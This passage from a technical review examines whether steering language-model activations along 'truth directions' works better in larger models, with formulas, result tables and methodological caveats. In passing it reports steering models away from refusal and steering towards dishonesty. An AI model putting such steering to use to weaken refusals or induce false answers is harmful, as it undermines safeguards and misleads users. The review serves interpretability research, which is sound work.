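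DoLa also failed to improve Llama 2 7B, which stayed at 29%. Since the gain disappeared between two generations of Llama at the same size, those two results are not enough to conclude that the method stops working in large models.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, both try to replace worked examples in a prompt. Da Silva and colleagues counted how often each method recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that a model reached with five examples. With default settings, function vectors did so in 20% of the combinations of model and task. Searching over the strength and the number of attention heads raised this to 52%, so testing only the default settings would have missed most of the successes. Task vectors reached the 90% level in 35% of combinations. They worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13B parameters, which is some evidence that the method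 is more dependable in larger models.

Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' design, including the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the vocabulary, but found no clear pattern. Post-training tended to help function vectors but hurt task vectors. Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences, but each size is still a separate training run.

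### Ceilings, missing knowledge and damage

A measure can also hide a difference between models when scores are already near its limit. If a model already refuses 95% of harmful requests, steering towards refusal can raise that rate by at most five percentage points. Ali and colleagues found that steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it at all three model sizes, and suggest that post-training had already brought the models close to maximum refusal. A difference can also be hidden when an intervention changes nearly every answer in every model, as in some experiments that count how often a truth verdict switches. Log probabilities help in both cases because they can keep changing after the answer has stopped changing.

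Missing knowledge can distort steering results as well as readings, because steering is unlikely to bring out an answer that the model never learned. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa used the logit lens to recover the right answer for 47% to 95% of the prompts that the model answered correctly, depending on the kind of question, but for at most 17% of the prompts it got wrong.

Steering that has a large effect may also damage the model's other abilities, and a model can seem much more steerable if the researcher tolerates a little more damage. Raj chose the steering strength that changed behaviour most while keeping the estimated loss on three general benchmarks within a limit. With a limit of one percentage point, the best choice was no steering at all in 32 of 56 cases. With a limit of three points, that was true in only one case.

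The choice of benchmarks also matters. At the three-point limit, accuracy fell by an average of about 10 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Raj had left out of the selection. That test used only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

### A checklist for fair comparison

- Comparable strength: set the push as a share of the activation's length, and test a range of strengths in every model.
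- Tuned layer: search equally widely in each model, then score the chosen layer and strength on new examples.
- Unsaturated measure: check how each model answers before steering, and use a measure that can still move in both directions.
- Equal knowledge: use only facts that every model gets right under a neutral prompt.
- Same model family: compare several sizes with the same kind of post-training, then repeat the comparison in another family.
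- Damage to other abilities: compare effects at the same loss of general ability, including on tasks that played no part in choosing the settings.

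## Are larger models easier to push into judging a false statement true?

The simplest test of a truth direction is to shift a model's activations while it labels short statements true or false. The facts are easy, so differences in knowledge matter less, and the answer is a single word, so nobody has to grade it. Marks and Tegmark ran this test on LLaMA-2 13B and 70B. Their best direction had nearly the same effect in both models, but many directions that barely worked in the 13B worked well in the 70B.

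### Where to intervene

Marks and Tegmark used a patching experiment to choose where to steer, swapping activations between prompts about Chicago and Toronto. Each prompt gave two other statements with their correct labels, one TRUE and one FALSE, before the claim to be judged.

Of the three groups of activations that changed the verdict, Marks and Tegmark steered the middle one, over the end of the statement and its full stop. The text there is the same in the Chicago and Toronto prompts, so the activations can differ only because earlier layers have already brought information about the city to that point. At the end of the prompt, the activations already encoded the verdict. When Marks and Tegmark converted them directly into token probabilities, words such as "true" and "TRUE" ranked highest. Steering there could therefore change the label without changing any judgement of the statement.

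This choice suits the 70B model less well. In the 7B and 13B models, patching revealed the middle group for statements about both cities and Spanish words. In the 70B model it did so only for cities, yet Marks and Tegmark scored all their interventions on Spanish words. Steering still had large effects on the 70B model, so a shift in the middle group can apparently change the model's verdict even on statements where it doesn't normally rely on that group.

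### The normalized indirect effect

Marks and Tegmark measured each verdict as a difference between two probabilities:

PD = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE)

This runs from −1, a confident FALSE, to +1, a confident TRUE. Let PD⁻ be the average over false statements and PD⁺ the average over true ones, both without steering. Let PD*⁻ be the average over false statements after adding the truth direction. The normalized indirect effect is then

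(PD*⁻ − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

Suppose a model averages −0.6 on false statements and +0.7 on true ones, and adding the direction raises the average on false statements to +0.4. The shift is 1.0 and the gap between the two original averages is 1.3, so the effect is 1.0/1.3 = 0.77.

The reverse test subtracts the direction from true statements and swaps true and false statements in the formula. If this moved the true statements from +0.7 to −0.7, the effect would be 1.4/1.3 = 1.08. A value above 1 means the model labels the steered true statements FALSE more confidently than it does actual false statements.

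An effect well below 1 can still change the verdict. In the invented example, the average crosses from FALSE to TRUE once the effect passes 0.6/1.3 = 0.46. Two directions with effects of 0.55 and 0.81 might therefore flip a similar number of verdicts and differ mainly in the confidence of the new verdicts.

### Results at 13B and 70B

Marks and Tegmark found ten truth directions for each model by applying three methods to four sets of true and false statements. The statements were about cities or about which of two numbers is larger, and two of the sets also contained the opposite statements, such as "smaller than" alongside "larger than". The methods were difference in means, logistic regression (the standard way to fit a linear probe) and the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, which needs pairs of opposites. The test statements were on a different topic, Spanish translation, and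 all had the form "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'".

The table also includes two directions from a set of likely and unlikely text that makes no factual claims.

| Statements used to find the direction | Method | False to true, 13B | False to true, 70B | True to false, 13B | True to false, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
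| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | Label-free | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 1.02 |
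| Larger than and smaller than | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Label-free | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The best false-to-true effect was 0.85 in the 13B model and 0.81 in the 70B model, both using difference in means on statements about cities and their negations. The best true-to-false effects were 0.97 and 1.03, respectively. So the largest effect hardly changes with size, though an effect already close to 1 has little room to grow.

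The weaker directions improved much more. Averaged over the four sets of true and false statements, the false-to-true effect of logistic-regression directions rose from 0.20 in the 13B model to 0.58 in the 70B model, and their true-to-false effect rose from 0.28 to 0.99. Across all ten truth directions, the false-to-true effect ranged from 0.07 to 0.85 in the 13B model and from 0.54 to 0.81 in the 70B model.

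Researchers who each tried only one method could therefore reach opposite conclusions about size. On the statements about cities, the false-to-true effect is four times as large in the 70B model with logistic regression, but falls from 0.77 to 0.58 with difference in means. Difference in means has a smaller false-to-true effect at 70B on three of the four sets, but a large gain on the fourth raises its average slightly, from 0.65 to 0.68.

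The small drop in the best effect is probably within the range of ordinary variation. Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated the best recipe on the 13B model in *MURANO*, which presents a software framework for such experiments. They obtained 0.88 for false to true and 0.98 for true to false, compared with Marks and Tegmark's 0.85 and 0.97. The false-to-true result thus differed by 0.03 on the same model, nearly as much as the 0.04 difference between the two model sizes. The reproduction makes the 13B result more credible, but Makou and colleagues didn't repeat the 70B experiment.

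The table has no results for the 7B model, although patching had identified a suitable place to intervene in it. Difference-in-means probes transferred less well between topics in that model, so steering might be weaker too, but this is only a guess. The comparison covers two sizes from one model family, so it can't show whether the gain is gradual or where it begins.

### Were the pushes equally strong?

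Part of the improvement at 70B may come from the strength of the pushes, because Marks and Tegmark scaled each one to the gap between the average false and true statements as its own probe measured it. The difference in means d covers that gap at its full length. A logistic-regression direction θ at an angle φ to d covers it, by its own probe's measure, at a shorter length:

‖θ‖ = ‖d‖ cos φ

At an angle of 60 degrees, θ is half as long as d, and the part of θ that lies along d is only a quarter as long as d. A probe that tilts away from the difference in means therefore gives a weaker push, which could explain some of the poor results for logistic regression in the 13B model. If the logistic regression directions lie closer to d in the 70B model, their effects would rise with model size even if both models used the truth direction in the same way. Testing a range of strengths in each model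 would show how much of the gain remains after accounting for the difference in push.

Vector length might also explain a result that surprised Marks and Tegmark. In the 13B model, adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones cut the false-to-true effect of difference in means from 0.71 to 0.26, even though probes trained on both kinds were better at classifying Spanish statements. Plots for this model showed true and false statements separating in opposite directions for the two kinds. Averaging the two kinds would cancel much of the difference between true and false and leave a short vector. A short vector can classify as well as a long one, because a statement's label depends only on which side of the midpoint it falls, but it pushes the model less. In the 70B model the two kinds share a direction, so little should cancel, and adding the "smaller than" statements barely changed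 the effect, from 0.67 to 0.66.

On this explanation, the 13B model might respond just as well to a longer push along the same vector. Nobody seems to have checked.

Marks and Tegmark added the vector to every activation in the middle group, which covers several layers. Makou and colleagues, reproducing the experiment, added it at two token positions in each layer from 8 to 14. The residual stream carries every addition forward, so by layer 14 each of those positions has received the vector seven times. The total push is then much larger than the gap between the average activations for false and true statements, which set the vector's length. The 70B model has twice as many layers as the 13B model, so if its middle group covers more layers, it also received more copies of the vector.

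### Why true statements flip more easily

In the 70B model, all ten truth directions closed at least 89% of the gap when pushing true statements towards FALSE. When pushing false statements towards TRUE, most closed about 60% and none closed more than 81%. So the large model is easier to push into judging a true statement false than a false one true.

One possible reason is that FALSE is the default answer. To label a translation TRUE, the model has to detect that the two words match. A push that removes evidence of a match could therefore make FALSE the more likely label without making the model represent the statement as false. Other models show some sign of such a default. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, asked models directly whether statements were true, false or neither. The models tended to overuse one label, which was "false" for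 Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. If random pushes of the same length also moved true statements towards FALSE in the 70B LLaMA-2 model, a default would be the more likely explanation.

Another possibility is that a model represents truth and falsehood along separate directions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained one probe to separate true statements from everything else and another to separate false statements from everything else. The two directions were not exact opposites, as they would be if truth and falsehood were two ends of one line. Their own probing method scored 1.93 on average across 16 models, on a measure that equals 1 for a single line and 2 for two fully independent directions.

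If truth and falsehood have separate directions, changing the truth signal would leave the falsehood signal unchanged, so pushes toward either TRUE or FALSE would be incomplete. If the model also answers FALSE by default, this would produce the pattern in the 70B model. Removing the truth signal from a true statement would be enough to get FALSE, but adding it to a false statement would have to outweigh the remaining falsehood signal. This explanation is speculative, and the models that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested had at most about 14 billion parameters.

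### Truth or likely text?

Two rows of the table come from passages that make no factual claims, which Marks and Tegmark also used to check their probes. The difference in means between passages with likely and unlikely endings gives a direction for how likely the text is, which shouldn't carry information about facts.

It nevertheless had a false-to-true effect of 0.70 in the 13B model and 0.68 in the 70B model. The 70B effect was larger than that of nine of the ten truth directions. Marks and Tegmark call the direction a surprisingly good baseline and leave open why it works, since the matching probe was poor at telling true statements from false ones.

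The choice of test statements probably contributes to the large false-to-true effects. In the Spanish statements, true text is usually also likely text, so a push that makes a wrong translation look likely could produce the label TRUE without involving a truth direction. This weakens the case that these effects reflect a change in judged truth.

When true statements were pushed towards FALSE, the likely-text direction scored only 0.27 in the 70B model, while the weakest truth direction scored 0.89. In the 13B model, the likely-text direction scored 0.54, higher than six of the ten truth directions. Truth directions therefore stand out from this control more clearly in the larger model, but only when the push is towards FALSE.

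A better test would steer the model while it judges negated statements, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'". True negated statements tend to be unlikely text, so a direction that tracks truth and one that tracks likelihood should push the verdict opposite ways. Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to test their probes but not their interventions.

### How many directions can change the verdict?

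*From Directions to Cones* included smaller models and counted how many separate directions could change a verdict. It tested chat versions of Qwen2.5 at 3B, 7B and 14B, and of Gemma-2 at 2B and 9B. The paper's limitations section gives a range of 1.5B to 7B, but its results are for these five models. Each model answered "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and kinds of animal.

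The researchers then searched for vectors that change the answer, adjusting them step by step to meet three goals. Adding a vector should turn "No" into "Yes" on false statements, and ablating it should turn "Yes" into "No" on true ones. Neither change should much affect the model's responses to unrelated instructions.

To find several directions at once, they searched for vectors v₁ to v_k at right angles to each other, then considered every mixture

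v = λ₁v₁ + … + λ_k v_k, with no λ below zero

The possible mixtures form a cone. If the whole cone relates to truth, any vector inside it should change answers, so the researchers tested 64 random mixtures from each cone. The table gives the average answer-switching rate, which is the percentage of correct answers that become wrong after ablation.

| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
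| Gemma-2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |

One direction changes almost 100% of verdicts on simple facts in every model, including the 2B one, so even a small model can have such a direction. But because the rate is near its maximum in every model, we can't tell from it whether the push works more strongly in larger ones.

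Model size matters more when the cone has more directions. With five, the 7B, 9B and 14B models still switch at least 97% of their answers, while the 3B model switches 65% and the 2B model 27%. Similarly, in the comparison between the two LLaMA-2 models, size mattered little for the best direction and much more for the rest. However, extra size seems to stop helping beyond 7B, since the 14B Qwen model does no better than the 7B one. In the 3B model, the rate rises and falls as the cone grows, which suggests that the search for directions is unreliable in that model.

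Larger models also have longer activation vectors, so a search has more possible directions in which to find ones that flip answers. The researchers selected directions for their effect on the answer, so some may have little to do with truth. The best ones came from the last token of the prompt, about 60% to 75% of the way through the layers. Marks and Tegmark avoided the end of the prompt because the activations there already encoded the model's answer. A direction applied there might change whether the model says "Yes" without changing whether it treats the statement as true.

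The researchers noticed that steered models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein" when they could use any word. So the vectors don't simply promote one English token, though they could still represent agreement in general. The same kind of search found no cone for whether a film review is positive or negative, which is some evidence that the search can't produce a working cone for just any property.

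A default answer could also inflate the rates. Ablation removes information, and a model that answered "No" to everything afterwards would score 100% by getting every true statement wrong, even though it no longer distinguished true statements from false ones. A high rate therefore shows that correct answers depended on the direction, but not that the model came to judge true statements false.

The vectors changed responses to unrelated instructions only slightly. On a measure of the shift in next-word probabilities, where zero means no change, the averages ranged from 0.026 to 0.045. The researchers had excluded vectors that scored above 0.1. These side effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model but greater in the 14B Qwen model than in the 7B one, so they don't explain why the smaller models did worse with several directions.

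### A test without a verdict

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether a truth direction affects how a model completes a fact. They split statements just before the word that makes them true or false. For "The city of Riga is in Latvia", they shifted the activation at "in" forwards and backwards along the direction. They measured how much each shift changed the log probability of "Latvia" and of a random replacement with the same number of tokens.

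The random word is there because a push can disturb all the model's predictions at once. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad remove this general disturbance with a difference-in-differences design, a method that compares a change in one group with the change in a control group. If Δ is the change in log probability from the unsteered model, the effect on the correct word beyond that on the random word is

β = (Δ⁺_correct − Δ⁻_correct) − (Δ⁺_random − Δ⁻_random)

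where + and − mark the forward and backward shifts. Suppose the forward shift raises the log probability of "Latvia" by 0.5 and the backward shift lowers it by 0.3, a difference of 0.8. If the same shifts raise the random word by 0.2 and lower it by 0.1, a difference of 0.3, then β is 0.5. A direction that moved both words equally would give zero.

They divide the size of β by the variation their statistical model doesn't explain and call the result the normalized interaction effect. It has the same initials as the normalized indirect effect, but it isn't a share of any gap, so a value of 0.4 here isn't comparable with 0.4 in the LLaMA-2 results.

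The tests covered 16 models with about 3B to 14B parameters, each on three topics: cities, medicines and word definitions. With the stronger of two pushes, the researchers' own method, which learns from every token in a statement and not just the last, had an average effect of 0.44. The difference in means had the weakest effect, 0.16. The researchers' method produced a statistically significant result in 41 of the 48 combinations of model and topic, compared with 24 for the difference in means.

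This looks like the opposite of what Marks and Tegmark found, but the experiments differ in at least two ways. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad computed the difference in means at the end of complete statements, then applied it before the statement had become true or false. A direction that separates true from false after "Latvia" may not help the model choose "Latvia". They also scaled each push by the spread of the probe's scores, so the four directions they compared may not have moved the activations equally far. Together, the two results suggest that a direction can work well for changing the model's verdict on a statement but poorly for changing which fact it states.

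The measure also ignores the sign of β, so a push towards truth would count as an effect even if it made the correct word less likely. Random variation can also raise the average above zero, because there are no negative results to offset the positive ones.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pooled the causal results over all models, so the averages don't show whether larger models respond more. The effect varied a lot between combinations of model and topic. For their own method, it averaged 0.44, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.28. Model size could explain some of that variation, but so could model family, topic or post-training. The models include Qwen2.5 at 7B and 14B, with and without post-training, and the code is public, so someone could compare at least those two sizes without designing a new experiment.

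## Does the intervention make larger models answer questions more truthfully?

A model can label a statement with one word, but it needs a sentence to answer a question, so a shift towards truth has to keep working over many tokens. Most researchers who test this use TruthfulQA. There, a fixed shift along a truth direction helps several 7B and 8B models but tends to help larger ones less. Two methods that measure each activation before shifting it had their biggest gains in a 32B model. But TruthfulQA scores depend partly on how answers are worded, so a higher score doesn't always mean a more truthful model.

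### How inference-time intervention works

Li and colleagues developed inference-time intervention on LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Every head produces its own short activation at each token, and the method changes some of these before the model adds them to the residual stream. It has four steps:

1. Attach true and false answers to the TruthfulQA questions, run each pair through the model, and record every head's activation at the last token.
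2. Train a separate probe on each of the 1,024 heads to tell true answers from false ones.
3. Rank the heads by how well their probes classify answers left out of training, and keep the best 48.
4. While the model writes a new answer, shift those 48 heads at every token.

The shift for one head is

a′ = a + ασθ

Here a is the head's activation, θ is its truth direction with length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ. Li and colleagues settled on α = 15, which shifts each chosen head's activation 15 standard deviations towards true answers. This shift is very large, but it affects fewer than 5% of the heads.

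One judge model labels each written answer as true or false, and another labels it as informative or not. The main score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, because a model that always replied "I have no comment" would get a perfect score on truth alone without answering any questions.

The intervention raised LLaMA-7B's combined score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while pushing along a random direction gave only 31.2%. On Alpaca, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Alpaca's gain was nearly three times as large, although the two models are the same size. Someone comparing models of different sizes could therefore easily mistake a difference in post-training for an effect of scale.

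Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reran the same method on LLaMA-7B in *Adaptive Activation Steering* and also found a gain, though a smaller one, from 23.1% to 29.9%. They attribute the different scores to the substitute they used for the original judge models, which OpenAI had retired by then.

### Why stronger steering stops helping

As the intervention strength α grows, more answers are true but fewer are informative. Suppose a weak intervention gives 40% true answers and 95% informative ones, for a combined score of 38% (the product of the two). A stronger one might give 60% and 85%, which raises the score to 51%. If a very strong one gives 90% and 30%, the score falls to 27%. Li and colleagues found in their own tests that the score rose and then fell in this way, and that at high strengths the model replied "I have no comment".

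*Steering When Necessary* (2025) shows the same trade-off in Llama-2-7B-chat with a method that intervenes only on some answers. As the researchers increased the strength of the intervention and the number of heads, the rate of true answers kept rising and the rate of informative answers fell.

The number of heads therefore needs tuning in each model, just as the strength does. A public version of Llama-2-70B-chat with the intervention built in uses 48 heads and α = 15, the same settings as the 7B model. Those 48 heads are less than 1% of the 70B model's 5,120. If the larger model gained little from the intervention, the reason might be that it changed the outputs of too few heads.

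### From 7B to 13B

Zou and colleagues used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where the model can't avoid a question by answering "I have no comment" because it only assigns probabilities to the listed answers. They steered the 7B and 13B LLaMA-2-Chat models in four ways. Each starts from a pair of prompts, one asking for a truthful answer and the other for an untruthful one.

The simplest method subtracts one prompt's last-token activations from the other's. The reading vector is the direction along which the activations under the two prompts differ most, measured over many instructions, and is the same for every question. The contrast vector is recomputed for each question by running the model on it under both prompts and using the difference in activations as the shift, which takes more than three times the usual computation. The fourth method trains an adapter, a small set of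 extra weights, to shift the activations in a similar way without the additional runs.

| Method | Gain at 7B (points) | Gain at 13B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt difference | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Reading vector | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| Contrast vector | 16.9 | 18.1 |
| Trained adapter | 11.3 | 11.6 |

Every method raised accuracy more at 13B, but for three of the four the difference was about ten questions or fewer out of 817. A single accuracy near 40% on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so those three differences could easily be chance. The reading vector's gain doubled, and that difference is less likely to be chance.

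Even so, the reading vector is only one way to find a fixed direction, and another, the prompt difference, shows almost no growth with model size. The contrast vector works much better than either, but it changes with each question, so its success doesn't show that a single truth direction works for all questions. The adapter is an even less direct test of a single direction because it changes the model's weights.

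At 7B, the contrast vector closed 17 points of the 28-point gap between the best reading of the model and its ordinary answers, and at 13B it closed nearly all of an 18-point gap. The larger share at 13B isn't good evidence that steering became more effective, because the gap was smaller partly due to worse readings. The 70B model had the widest gap and would have been a far better test, but the steering results stop at 13B.

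### Empty answers in larger LLaMA models

Wang and colleagues tested models with up to 65 billion parameters, using a method based on inference-time intervention. They suspected that different kinds of misconception need different directions. For each training question, they subtracted the average activation over false answers from the average over true ones. They then clustered these difference vectors and trained separate probes for each cluster.

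They also made the push depend on the activation. For one head and one cluster it is

α(1 − p(a) + β)v

where p(a) is the probe's estimate that the activation belongs to a true answer, v is the cluster's direction and β is a constant. An activation that already resembles those for true answers gets a smaller push.

On LLaMA-7B, using several directions raised the combined score much more than varying the strength did. The score was 27.6% with a single direction at fixed strength. Varying the strength raised it to 29.7%, using several directions raised it to 40.4%, and making both changes raised it to 42.3%. A single direction apparently leaves out much of what separates true from false answers on this benchmark, at least in the 7B model.

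Wang and colleagues found, however, that steering larger models produced more replies such as "I have no comments", which lowered the informative rate. They conclude that steering methods do not scale well beyond 7B parameters, and say that results Li and colleagues posted online for larger models support this conclusion.

Their remedy was few-shot prompting, which puts a few example questions and answers in the prompt. The table shows their results with these examples, before and after steering. They used only about 40 training questions to find the directions for these runs.

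| LLaMA model | True answers, before | True answers, after | Combined score, before | Combined score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 43.2% | 54.2% | 39.5% | 46.6% |
| 13B | 51.3% | 67.0% | 43.4% | 46.0% |
| 33B | 52.0% | 65.2% | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| 65B | 58.1% | 72.3% | 48.8% | 50.4% |

Steering improved both scores at every model size, but only the rate of true answers improved more in the larger models than at 7B. That rate rose by 11 points at 7B and by 13 to 16 points in the larger models. The combined score rose by 7.1 points at 7B, 2.6 at 13B, 6.8 at 33B and 1.6 at 65B.

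The informative rate, which is the combined score divided by the rate of true answers, explains the difference. Steering lowered it from about 91% to 86% in the 7B model and from 84% to 70% in the 65B model. So even with the examples in the prompt, steering made both models give more uninformative answers, and the increase was larger at 65B. Some of the larger model's extra "true" answers are probably refusals.

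Multiple-choice accuracy avoids this problem, and the same steering improved it very little. The gains were 0.4 points at 7B, 2.3 at both 13B and 33B, and 0.8 at 65B. If larger models responded more strongly to steering, we'd expect at least the 65B model to gain more than this.

Differences between models of about the same size are also larger than most of these. Without the examples, Wang and colleagues' method raised the combined score by 19.2 points in the original LLaMA-7B but only 7.0 in Llama 2 7B. Vicuna, another version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, gained 5.8 points, while Llama-2-7B-chat gained 16.9.

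The judge model adds further uncertainty. Wang and colleagues also asked ten experts to rate answers. For the unsteered LLaMA-7B, the experts rated 23.4% of answers true and the judge 24.0%. After steering, the experts rated 47.9% true and the judge 58.0%. The judge overstated the gain by nearly ten points for this model, but slightly understated it for Llama-2-7B-chat. If the judge's errors also vary with model size, they could create or hide a trend in the table.

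### Feedback and the 32B model

An intervention that adds the same vector every time takes no account of what the model's layers do with it. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, treat steering as a control problem, similar to holding a vehicle on course. They set a target for how far the activation should lie along the truth direction at each layer, measure where it actually lies, and push according to the shortfall:

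u = (β* − v·h)Kv

Here u is the push, h is the activation, v is that layer's difference-in-means direction scaled to length 1, and β* is the target. If the activation has already reached the target, the push is zero. The target is a chosen multiple of the distance between the average activations for true and false examples, so it adapts to each layer's scale.

The matrix K adjusts the push to account for its effect on later layers. Skifstad and colleagues compute K in advance, treating each layer as approximately linear to estimate how a change at one layer will affect the next. They also tested a simpler controller that has the same target but doesn't estimate these effects. It responds to the current shortfall, the total of past shortfalls and how fast the shortfall is changing.

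The next table gives the change in the combined TruthfulQA score, in percentage points.

| Model | Score without steering | Inference-time intervention | Simple feedback | Feedback with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 48.6% | −1.1 | +9.6 | +19.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 46.2% | +7.0 | +16.8 | +17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 53.2% | +3.8 | +8.3 | +23.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.3% | −2.1 | +23.2 | +29.4 |

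Inference-time intervention helped the 8B and 14B models but slightly hurt the 32B one, which fits Wang and colleagues' warning about larger models. Both feedback methods did best at 32B. The 32B model's informative rate was 97.0% before steering and 97.6% with the forecasting method, so steering a large model towards truth doesn't necessarily make it answer "I have no comment" more often.

The two Qwen models offer the cleanest comparison because they come from the same family. From 14B to 32B, the gain from feedback with a forecast grew by about 6 points and the gain from simple feedback by about 15, while inference-time intervention went from helping to hurting. One pair of models can't establish a trend, but this pair shows that whether the effect grows or shrinks with model size can depend on the steering method.

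The 32B model's larger gain came with only slightly more damage than the 14B model's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the forecasting method lowered the 14B model's score by 7.1 points and the 32B model's by 7.4. The simple controller lowered them by 2.9 and 3.6. Skifstad and colleagues hadn't used MMLU to choose the settings, so it is a reasonable check on side effects. The forecasting method makes answers more truthful, but a 7-point loss is a substantial drawback.

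The scores themselves also call for some caution. Skifstad and colleagues used 7B models fine-tuned for TruthfulQA as judges, and an answer might score well with them because it is written in the benchmark's usual style. Two other methods in their results have exactly the same truth scores for Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3 8B. This looks like a copying error, so the table above omits those methods.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

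All these experiments used models that had not been trained to give wrong answers. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) instead fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, from 1.4B to 9B parameters, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong ones. The truth direction was the difference between the two copies' average activations.

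Reading worked almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.9997 in every model, but steering did not. An early attempt with a fixed strength had no effect in two of seven runs (three of the seven were repeats on Gemma-2 2B). Zolfaghari then set the strength as a multiple of the activation's average length, and every run showed some change, but the changes made little sense. The copy of Gemma-2 9B trained on correct answers got 43% of the test questions wrong without steering, 62% wrong when steered towards dishonesty, and 58% wrong when steered equally hard towards honesty.

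Incoherent text probably explains much of this. In the sample answers Zolfaghari inspected, the steered models often repeated the same word or string dozens of times. The scoring method compared each answer with correct and incorrect reference answers, so its scores mean little for gibberish. With only 60 questions per setting, most of the differences were also small compared with random variation. Zolfaghari draws no conclusion about whether the direction affects answers.

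Calibration put the pushes in the same units across models, but they were far too strong: even the weakest was as long as the activation itself. Wu and colleagues had already made Llama-3.1-8B repeat "Parisian" with a push about a third of that length. Zolfaghari also steered at the layer where the probe did best, which was one of the first three layers in four of the five models. Smaller pushes in the middle layers might work better.

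The direction may not have represented honesty. When Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies on data unrelated to honesty, a probe could tell those apart almost perfectly too, so fine-tuning alone can make copies easy to distinguish. Those copies differed mostly along another direction, which is some evidence that the honesty direction was not just a general effect of fine-tuning. But rewording the questions cut the honesty direction's AUC to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely above chance, in every model from 1.4B to 9B. Because the direction depended so heavily on the wording of its training questions, shifting it was unlikely to make answers generally more truthful at any model size.

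### What does a higher TruthfulQA score mean?

When the benchmark came out in 2021, larger models did worse on it. GPT-J, with 6B parameters, was 17% less truthful than GPT-Neo with 125M, according to a summary in *Think Before You Lie* (2026). Larger models had apparently become better at repeating common misconceptions. But in Wang and colleagues' tests with example questions, truthfulness before any steering rises from 43% at 7B to 58% at 65B. The share of false answers left to correct therefore changes with model size, and whether it rises or falls depends on the models and the prompt.

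*HalluLens* (2025) points out that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date, so a steered model could lose marks for giving the correct answer. *DISCO* (2025) reports that the benchmark's developers have since removed outdated questions and now recommend a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question. Zou and colleagues used the older multiple-choice format, in which a test-taker can often find the right answer by picking the odd one out.

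The newer version has a similar weakness. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers' wording, including negation, hedging and length. Without access to the questions, it labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Negation was the most useful feature, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negative words. This is unsurprising, since the right response to a misconception is often to deny it.

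A truth direction trained on these answers could therefore partly be a direction for denial and caution. Namjoo and colleagues found evidence of this by training classifiers on the activations of small models and testing them on 131 new pairs of answers, in which the false answers contained the negations and hedges and the true ones were plain assertions. A classifier trained on Llama-3.2-3B's activations for the full benchmark chose the true answer 27% of the time, well below chance. When they removed the pairs whose wording most strongly indicated which answer was true and trained on the remaining 476, accuracy rose to 45%. The two versions performed about equally well on ordinary questions, at 63% and 61%.

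This is a particular problem for inference-time intervention and for Wang and colleagues' method, because both learn their directions from TruthfulQA and are then scored on it. A shift that made a model output "No, there is no evidence that..." more often would raise its score without giving it better access to the information it has learned. Zou and colleagues took their directions from general instructions, which lowers this risk but doesn't remove it, because the same wording still raises benchmark scores. Testing steering at every model size on the 476 remaining pairs would show how much of each gain depends on these cues.

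Removing pairs can't fix memorization. The questions and answers have been public for years, so newer models were probably trained on many of them. If larger models have memorized more of them, steering might help a 32B model reproduce the benchmark's own answers but not help a 2B model that hasn't memorized them. The truth direction would then appear to have a stronger effect in the larger model.

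Testing on new questions avoids both problems, and the little evidence available suggests much smaller gains. Wang and colleagues applied the directions and settings they had found on TruthfulQA to LLaMA-7B on two other tests. Its score rose from 50.6% to 52.5% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and from 35.0% to 36.9% on MMLU. The same model had gained 19 points on TruthfulQA. Smaller gains were likely on the other tests because TruthfulQA targets misconceptions, but when gains are only about 2 points, a difference between model sizes is hard to detect.

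## Can it stop larger models from lying about what they know?

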